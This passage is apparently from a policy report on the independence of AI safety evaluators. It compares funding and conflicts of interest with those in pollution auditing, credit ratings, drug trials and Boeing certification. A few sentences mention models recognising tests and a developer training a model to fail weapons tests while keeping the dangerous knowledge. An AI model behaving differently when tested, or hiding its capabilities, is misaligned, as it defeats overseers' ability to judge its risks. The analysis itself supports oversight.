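Other pollsters also find little trust in AI companies, so that result doesn't depend on Anthropic's honesty. Anthropic's selection of results is harder to check. The company calls the publication a "snapshot" and published it six months after the interviews ended. It plans to repeat the survey regularly, which should help readers see whether it drops the question about trust from later editions.

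The survey's huge sample reduces the national margin of sampling error to 0.6 percentage points, but it can't correct for differences between people who join an online panel and people who don't. Annenberg's survey had one-fortieth as many respondents but dealt with this problem better, because it used a panel recruited by probability sampling.

Other sponsors also have interests. The AI Policy Institute reports broad support for the kind of rules it studies. Just Capital sells companies a service that compares their disclosures with public expectations, so it benefits if companies think disclosure builds trust. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that Americans would rather leave decisions about its development to scientific organisations and government regulators than to technology companies. That ranking is plausible because Anthropic,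 whose interests differ from the institute's, also found that experts and governments ranked above companies.

### What people know and what they do

Many respondents know little about the companies they are judging. Ninety per cent of Verasight's sample had heard of ChatGPT, but only 51 per cent had heard of Anthropic's Claude. Presumably few people know what a system card is or could name an outside evaluator, though none of these polls measures this.

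This makes the popularity of "independent experts" hard to interpret. Respondents may picture a university professor with no connection to the industry rather than Apollo Research, which developers pay, or METR, which needs developers' cooperation. Some of the 72 per cent who supported the idea in Gallup's poll might change their minds if they learned how a particular evaluator is funded. Pollsters could find out by describing real arrangements instead of using the word "independent".

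Surveys also show that many people use AI despite reporting little trust in it or the companies developing it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of the 5,119 adults in Pew's February survey used AI chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although about six in ten had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. According to TechSpot, a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026 found that only 27 per cent had never used AI tools, but 76 per cent trusted AI hardly ever or only sometimes. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63 per cent had used AI and 58 per cent had little or no trust in it.

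Rising use of AI is poor evidence that the public accepts developers' claims about catastrophic risk. People have good reasons to use a product they don't trust. They can check a draft email before sending it, and some have employers who expect them to use AI. Distrust does keep some people away from chatbots. Of the non-users in Pew's survey, 54 per cent gave privacy as a major reason and 45 per cent gave doubts about accuracy. But these worries concern the user's own experience. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims may never have used it, so giving up chatbots offers no protection.

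In Anthropic's survey, the 6 per cent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did. They were no less likely to want government involvement, with 74 per cent in favour compared with 71 per cent overall. In Annenberg's survey, 63 per cent of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71 per cent of non-users who thought so.

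The polls conflict on whether heavy users want to slow AI down. Anthropic found them much less inclined to slow or stop its development, but Just Capital found that 78 per cent of daily users supported a pause or slowdown, compared with 72 per cent of all adults. Just Capital asked about a slowdown that would let people evaluate each new model more carefully, which may have appealed to people who rely on the models. Its sample was also small and not randomly selected, so the six-point difference is weak evidence.

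Just Capital also asked whether a slowdown would increase people's trust in AI models, and 55 per cent said it would. They were predicting their reaction to something that hadn't happened, so their answers may be no better a guide than the Dutch psychiatrists' stated distrust of drug companies was. A government would have to measure trust before and after introducing slower releases or outside reviews to know whether they reassured people.

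## Evidence on whether payment and employment change what reviewers report

Survey respondents suspect AI companies of putting themselves first, and doctors say that a sponsor can influence a trial. Hardly anyone can check an AI evaluator's verdict against the truth, so it is difficult to find out whether these concerns are justified for AI. Researchers have been able to make this kind of check in some other industries. The most convincing case comes from western India, where economists and a state regulator changed how factories got their pollution auditors, then sent someone else to measure the pollution again.

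### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced private pollution audits because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the state's limits. Every year, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and a factory that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

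*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories, auditors and the board all said the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. For what they were paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

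The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system for 2009 and 2010, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
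- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the ordinary system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the limit for airborne particles, and nearly three-quarters of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. In the repeat checks, only 19 per cent of readings were in that range, and 59 per cent were over the limit.

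The repeat checks did not find the auditors' cluster of readings just below the legal limit, which they should have found if factories had been aiming to pollute exactly as much as the law allowed. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to hide a client's good results, so some auditors were probably writing down a number just below the limit without taking a sample.

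Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors announced their visits in advance, so a factory could have made an honest auditor look dishonest by running its filters specially that day. But factories in the new system could do the same, and their auditors' readings came much closer to the repeat checks.

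In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one, so the difference was not due to the new system attracting more honest firms alone.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, gives this as a 28 per cent cut in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the ordinary system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings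 reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings are genuine.

The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Better information changed what factories did only where a penalty was likely. The board threatened to close the factory or ordered its electricity cut off in more than 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit.

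The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence about two of them. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began. The researchers didn't randomise that date, so something else might have changed at the same time. Auditing firms whose work had recently been rechecked at a factory in the ordinary system reported more accurately at other such factories, perhaps because they now realised that repeat checks could happen there.

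Higher fees probably did little by themselves, since an unsupervised auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers. Nothing isolates the effect of random assignment or the central fund, the parts that most directly reduced the auditor's dependence on the client, so the trial doesn't prove that pooled funding makes reviewers honest. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who faced checks but relied on factories for work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

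They tentatively estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per factory and brings benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that collusion between the auditors and the people doing the repeat checks may take longer than two years to develop. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in who audits whom.

### Credit ratings before and after 1974

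A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In the early 1970s, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings, while its rival Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. S&P switched to charging issuers in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. A general improvement in companies' finances would have raised Moody's ratings too, so it cannot explain why the gap closed.

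The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, but Jiang and colleagues calculate that it saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A change in S&P's methods that year would not obviously explain why the rise was limited to these bonds.

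This doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. S&P might have been too strict when investors paid, and Moody's is an imperfect benchmark because issuers paid it throughout. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, tests accuracy more directly by looking at defaults. Companies that had been with an agency for longer had better ratings than similar companies, yet they defaulted no less often. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

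Charging the readers of a report doesn't remove all bias either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so an investor who wants a risky, high-yielding bond also wants it to be rated highly. A business that has already built its products on an AI model might similarly prefer an evaluator that passes the model.

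### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship than any other field. In 2017 Lundh and four colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

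The review's main results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that if 50 of every 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
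| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Found favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Reached a conclusion that agreed with their results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not rated in the summary |

The figure for harms is so uncertain that the true effect could be large in either direction. This limits its use for judging safety claims, which are claims about harm.

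Lundh and colleagues also checked for common flaws in trials, such as poor randomisation or losing track of patients, and did not find more of them in sponsored studies. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed whatever was skewing the results, so the American physicians who discounted even rigorous company trials had some reason to.

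A company might also get better results because it funds trials of drugs that it has good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that had different funders but tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs, or the same drug against a placebo. For example, Effexor, an antidepressant sold by Wyeth, did better than its competitor Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the alternatives looked 49 per cent larger when its manufacturer was involved.

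Company-funded studies sometimes report smaller benefits than other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments on a type of heart drug, found larger benefits in the studies without company money. The company-funded studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), though a difference of that size could be chance. Academics may also prefer striking results, because they have careers to make.

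### How results tilt without fraud

Many of Gujarat's auditors were making up data, but a drug company can get favorable studies without anyone doing that. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways this can happen that the Cochrane reviewers identified, from how a company frames its question to the "spin" it puts on the conclusions.

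A study's conclusion can depend on which question the researchers choose. Oostrom describes a 1996 review, without company sponsorship, which found that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb did not work for major depression. Critics pointed out that the patients in this trial were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters didn't claim it helped such people. Both findings could be correct, but a doctor who saw only a headline about the second would be misled about mild cases.

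Companies also choose what to compare their product with. Oostrom found that they tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors. This adds to the 49 per cent advantage, which comes only from trials that made the same comparison. Similarly, an AI developer measuring how much a model helps a novice with dangerous biology could compare it with an internet search or with its own previous model. If it always chose the previous model, each release might seem to give only slightly more help, even if the total increase over several releases was large.

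In Oostrom's data, though, selective publication seems to be the main cause of the sponsorship effect. Trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and this link was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered in advance between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent had results in her sample. If roughly three trials went missing for every one published, and the missing ones resembled the unpublished trials she could find, including them would remove about 90 per cent of the sponsorship effect. She stresses that this estimate is rough. Measured differences in trial design, such as dosage and the severity of patients' illness, explained only about 4 per cent of the effect, but the margin of error is wide and a sponsor might influence things that nobody records.

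Each published trial could therefore be reported honestly while the set as a whole misleads readers. A developer would mislead in the same way by hiring three reviewers and publishing only the favourable review. The people who ran one trial may not know what happened to the others.

Readers can seldom tell how involved a sponsor was. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 published trials that compared statins with other drugs. Ninety-five disclosed company funding, but only 20 of those disclosed what the company did, and only one stated that the company had no part in the design and analysis.

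Registering trials in advance seems to reduce the effect of sponsorship. In 2005 leading medical journals began to publish only trials that researchers had registered before enrolling patients, and the effect fell afterwards. It was also smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other rules and habits were changing in the same years, so Oostrom can't attribute the whole decline to registration. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results still favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of the trials that companies funded alone and 80 per cent of those they funded with others. The most cited trials may favour sponsors partly because successful drugs attract more citations.

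### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Employees usually depend on a company more than contractors do, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check on its behalf that Boeing's aircraft designs meet FAA rules. In March 2017 the FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

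After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found several cases in which authorised representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

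That representative noticed a problem but reported it only to the employer. If this is common, the most useful warnings about a product may be in a company's internal messages and missing from the regulator's file. An outside evaluator of an AI model would then learn more from reading those messages, or from talking to staff in private, than from asking the company for a summary.

The committee also examined a 2016 survey about undue pressure. Such surveys can show how many people feel pushed to approve something, but not how many gave in, and staff who fear their managers may not answer frankly. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's poll of 16 of its own technical staff.

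The 737 MAX is a single case, which investigators examined because it had gone terribly wrong. They had no similar aircraft certified by government employees to compare it with, so we can't tell how much difference it made that Boeing employed the certifiers. Some of the failures were plainly due to incompetence, such as expecting pilots to react faster than they did. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, which the committee took as a sign that the regulations needed fixing. An AI developer could likewise keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model.

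### Which lessons apply to AI

Selective publication probably carries over most directly from medicine to AI, because a company only has to run many tests and choose which ones to report. AI developers can rerun a test in an afternoon, whereas a late-stage drug trial costs about $35 million on average, so AI developers have many more results to choose from. Registering tests in advance should help for the same reason it helped in medicine, provided someone compares the register with what the developer publishes.

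The repeat checks would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat limits airborne particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later. There is no agreed limit like that for a model's ability to help with a bioweapon or to sabotage its developer's work, and two honest evaluators might disagree about what "very low" means. A second team could rerun an automated test or repeat an attack on a filter, and that would be worth paying for. But a bonus for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare against. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second opinion on a question of judgement, their safest course would be to guess the other team's answer.

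Surprise checks may be less effective for AI models that can detect testing than for factories. Factory managers cannot clean up for a visit they don't expect, but a model may recognise a second test as easily as the first.

The market for AI evaluations is also much smaller. Gujarat's regulator could randomly assign dozens of audit firms to hundreds of factories, and an auditor who lost one client could find others. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and few evaluators have the skills to test them. Random assignment would do little to make evaluators independent if only two or three were qualified and each had already worked for the same developers.

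Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay for more than a year before they rotate if a client's business takes a long time to learn. That would suit AI, but Mählmann's finding about long relationships is a reason to set an end date. Auditors in a small market may also guard their reputations more carefully, but Duflo and colleagues doubt that this is enough without a regulator, given the record of American auditors and rating agencies.

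The biggest difference is that the law required Gujarat's factories to admit an auditor, while most AI developers face no such requirement and can end an arrangement with an evaluator they find too harsh. Even with the requirement, about 30 per cent of the factories in the study filed no report in a given year. A common fund could pay the salary of an evaluator whose arrangement had ended, but it could not restore their access to the developer.

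## Counts of who tests AI models and who pays the testers

Gujarat's pollution board could look up which firm had audited each factory, but AI has no such register, so researchers have to assemble one from what developers and evaluators choose to publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, links every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the body responsible for it, and that body to its funders.

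Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations in the map themselves. Outsiders ran about 166, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

A high share of internal tests isn't bad in itself, since developers know their models best and ought to test them heavily. If a developer ran five tests and outsiders ran two, doubling the developer's tests would raise the internal share from 71 to 83 per cent without reducing the number of outside tests.

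Developers also decide what goes into a system card. Leicht points out that they can boost the findings that suit them through what they feature there and how they grant access. If an academic breaks a model's safeguards after its release, the work is counted only if a developer cites it. The 68 per cent therefore describes the evidence that developers present, and outsiders may account for a larger share of everything published about their models.

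It can also be hard to say who an evaluation belongs to. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the distinction between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes unclear. If a university writes a test and a developer runs it, a researcher could reasonably credit either.

Not all outside work checks a developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes outsiders who check the developer's own tests and reasoning, those who test the model with their own methods, and those who supply expertise or labour that the developer lacks. For example, a virologist hired to write test questions supplies expertise but does not check the developer's conclusions.

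### Concentrated funding and missing money

The ICML paper also found that funding was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. Tests of this kind compare the real links between evaluators and funders with many simulated sets in which each link is assigned to a funder at random. In a hypothetical case with 30 links and 15 funders, the average funder would have two links, and the busiest would usually have four or five by chance. Chance alone would be very unlikely to give any funder 12.

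A result above chance is unsurprising, because foundations don't award grants at random and few of them are interested in AI risk. The result does mean that several evaluators might shrink at once if one large funder lost interest, but it does not show that funders distort evaluators' findings. Evaluators who share a funder may also share its view of which risks deserve testing, which makes their agreement with one another less informative.

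Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds tests for models. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations with stated sums between June 2022 and October 2026. About $48 million of that, or 96 per cent, came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

The funding map can include only money that evaluators and funders disclose. Epoch leaves out donations under $70,000 and may leave out commissioned work under $30,000. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with AI labs among the subjects the policy covers. An outsider can't assume that any evaluator's public list of funding sources is complete, though this doesn't mean that METR hides large donors.

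Undisclosed funding affects the paper's two findings differently. An evaluator that doesn't disclose a developer's fee looks independent, so the count of evaluators with developer funding is a minimum. The concentration figure could be too high or too low. It would be too high if large foundations publish their grants while small donors stay anonymous, and too low if one developer paid several evaluators without disclosing it. Statistical significance doesn't rule out either error, because the test accounts only for chance in the disclosed links.

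A list of funders also doesn't show what the funders own. Money from a foundation whose wealth came from AI shares might count as philanthropic.

### How evaluators pay their way

Only a few organisations test AI models. Brundage and colleagues name four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and the British and American government institutes. They say that few developers take part, and that those who do take part voluntarily.

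METR is funded by donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as well as several foundations, pooled philanthropic funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It refuses money from AI companies and their employees, but its stated rule doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

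Free use of models is the largest exception to METR's financial independence from developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of their models. METR uses these for general research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would raise the cost of work unrelated to that developer's models. Having five suppliers reduces this risk a little, because if an offended developer cut off access, METR could do its everyday programming with another's models.

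METR also receives government money. The UK AI Security Institute supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. Both bodies can use a competent evaluator whether or not a particular company's model passes.

Grants make an evaluator less dependent on money from the companies it evaluates, but they can be erratic. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the annual revenue of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. The drop may look worse than it was, because charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it. Even so, Redwood's assets shrank from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, and an organisation with shrinking assets is less free to turn down money.

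Other evaluators, such as Apollo Research, charge the developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* argues that outside assessors protect the company against "self-confirmation". According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates them with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to positive results, though an assessor may still hope for another contract.

Laws may make it more common for developers to pay their auditors directly. Illinois now requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Having the audited company hire the auditor resembles the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat before the experiment.

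### Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator and business partner

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its models from the inside. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models, assessing whether they pursue aims their makers did not intend, and testing safeguards.

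Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI models. The $2 billion in the title of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, is the sum of the two. These are expected investments, not a fee from Anthropic to Accenture. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $1 billion would come to $200 million a year. The nonprofit METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all.

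Accenture was already in business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help other companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. So Accenture buys Claude, earns money by installing it for clients, and will now judge whether it is safe. Accenture could lose some consulting work if its verdict is harsh, even if its evaluation contract is secure.

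Accenture takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, so it should easily pass the fee threshold that other professions use to judge independence, as well as Anthropic's own looser test. But it fails the test that Brundage and colleagues propose, which requires a strict separation of auditing from consulting.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warned against such a mixture a year earlier in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Their example was Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen collapsed even though it was large and had a reputation to lose.

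Anthropic concedes part of the criticism, acknowledging that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money and will pay directly because neither arrangement exists yet. But a company with a billion dollars for the purpose could have helped to start a pool. Koivula and Tlaie had proposed that the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, start one.

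The best argument for the deal is that it gives Accenture an insider's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that most outside evaluators have never seen a developer's live internal systems, and Anthropic argues that this access will let Accenture verify whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. Better access could make even a lenient evaluator worth having, but Accenture has no record as an embedded evaluator, so nobody yet knows how lenient it will be.

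Accenture's other partnerships further complicate its incentives. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before its deal with Anthropic. Accenture therefore needs companies to keep buying AI, whether or not Anthropic beats its rivals, and an alarming finding about any leading model could make its clients hesitate.

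### FrontierMath and a funder's right to stay hidden

Anthropic announced its financial tie at the start, but OpenAI's tie to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, became public late. Epoch built the test, and OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the nonprofit's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before announcing the test in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch revealed OpenAI's funding on 20 December, according to FeedBagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*, and OpenAI used FrontierMath to show off o3. Anyone mapping funders in the weeks before 20 December would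 have missed OpenAI.

Even then Epoch did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch disclosed this in the later clarification. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known the details either, though the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch conceded that it should have been more open with them.

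A developer that holds the answers could train a model on them or steer its training towards similar problems. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI did so. Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to guard against this risk. A much lower score on those problems than on the rest would be a warning sign.

The check is rough because it uses only 50 problems. A model that can solve 25 per cent of such problems could easily score anywhere between 13 and 37 per cent on them by chance, so a moderate advantage from seeing the other answers might go unnoticed. OpenAI would also have the wording of the 50 problems, and a determined company could pay mathematicians to solve them.

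Epoch says in its defence that a test of this quality is expensive and that it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed. It remained free to test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. It has since promised to disclose sponsorship and access to data from the start, and now includes work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic in its list of funders. Coefficient Giving later paid $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, and OpenAI commissioned an audit of its data in 2026.

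Developers want high scores on FrontierMath, which measures mathematical ability, but they usually want low scores on tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. A developer with early access to the questions in a weapons test could train its model to refuse or fail them without removing the dangerous knowledge. Epoch's safeguards of early disclosure and hidden answers would therefore be useful for safety tests too, but the questions should also be hidden from the developer.

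### Jobs and shares

A map of funders doesn't show who used to work for whom. Many of the people who can test advanced models learned how at the companies that make them, and some will want to go back. Koivula and Tlaie compare evaluators who later take jobs at the companies they assessed with regulators who join the firms they oversaw. Knowing which companies pay well is enough to tempt an evaluator, even without a job offer.

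METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, which should make a developer's job offer less attractive. But base salary excludes shares, which are often a large part of what a developer pays, and an evaluator that relies on donors has to raise the money for high salaries every year.

People also move between developers or evaluators and the organisations that fund this work. A grant officer who once worked for an evaluator may understand its plans unusually well but may also find it hard to refuse old colleagues. Former developer staff can become funders themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, gave Epoch $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark. A donation like that may come with no conditions, but the label "individual donor" would leave out the donor's past work for a developer, which a reader might want to know about.

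Banning all moves between AI developers and evaluators would do damage, because an evaluator without former developer employees might not know what to ask for. Those employees know which internal records exist and which tests the company finds embarrassing. Waiting periods are a compromise, but people have to give up income during them, and the best-paid work in the field is at developers.

Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave an AI company usually cannot sell their shares for some time, so a newly hired evaluator may still own part of a former employer without wanting to. If those shares were worth $1 million and the evaluator's unfavourable report lowered the company's value by 5 per cent, the evaluator would lose $50,000.

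The same reasoning applies to developers' own staff, who carry out most of the evaluations in system cards and commonly receive part of their pay in shares. For these employees, a delayed release is a certain loss in the near term. Their shares also give them a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but that disaster may never happen. A developer could instead pay its risk assessors in cash, keeping their total pay the same so that the change didn't drive them into other jobs.

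Organisations can own shares too. Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would let it do more when its work matters most, presumably because those stocks would do well if AI advanced quickly. A diversified holding gives Epoch little reason to favour one developer over another, but some reason to hope that the industry prospers.

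### What the proposed remedies would fix

Outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own work. According to Dave and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal of people with conflicts of interest. METR contributed to the standard.

Other proposals would change who pays. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, advised by industry and civil society. Governments could also pay, by testing models themselves, hiring contractors or giving grants, all included in Thurnherr and colleagues' classification of who might develop evaluations.

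| Remedy | Conflict it removes or reduces | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No pay that depends on results | A reward for a favourable verdict | Hope of the next contract |
| Recusal | Shares, recent jobs and personal ties of the people on a project | Their organisation's own income |
| Minimum terms of access | Fear of getting less to work with after a harsh report | The developer's freedom to choose another evaluator |
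| Pooled industry fund | Choice and payment by the company under test | Dependence on the industry as a whole |
| Public funding | Dependence on company fees and private donors | The government's own aims and budget cuts |

Recusal works best in a large organisation. An evaluator with a dozen specialists, half of them from the same developer, might have nobody left to test that developer's models. If recusal only required those specialists to stay silent about their old employer, the organisation would lose the knowledge it hired them for.

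The size of a pooled fund would depend on how each company's contribution was calculated. Capital spending goes mostly to data centres and equipment, so if the charge were based on it, a developer that rented its computing from another company could build very powerful models and owe little. A charge based on total spending on computing would be harder to avoid. Anthropic's expected yearly spending under the Accenture deal is at least four times the most that any one company would have paid under the plan.

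Companies could leave a voluntary fund if they disliked its evaluators, so its managers would still have some of the incentive to please companies that the plan is meant to remove. Compulsory contributions would solve this. Koivula and Tlaie also propose protections that include regularly rotating evaluators who work with a single company, and a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Rotation would require more evaluators than exist now, but a fund with a steady income might increase the supply.

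Public money would let an evaluator refuse both fees and donations, but the evaluator would then face the same political pressures as government institutes. If a government, an industry pool and private donors each paid part of its income, no single payer would control it. The Health Effects Institute similarly drew funding from both carmakers and their regulator.

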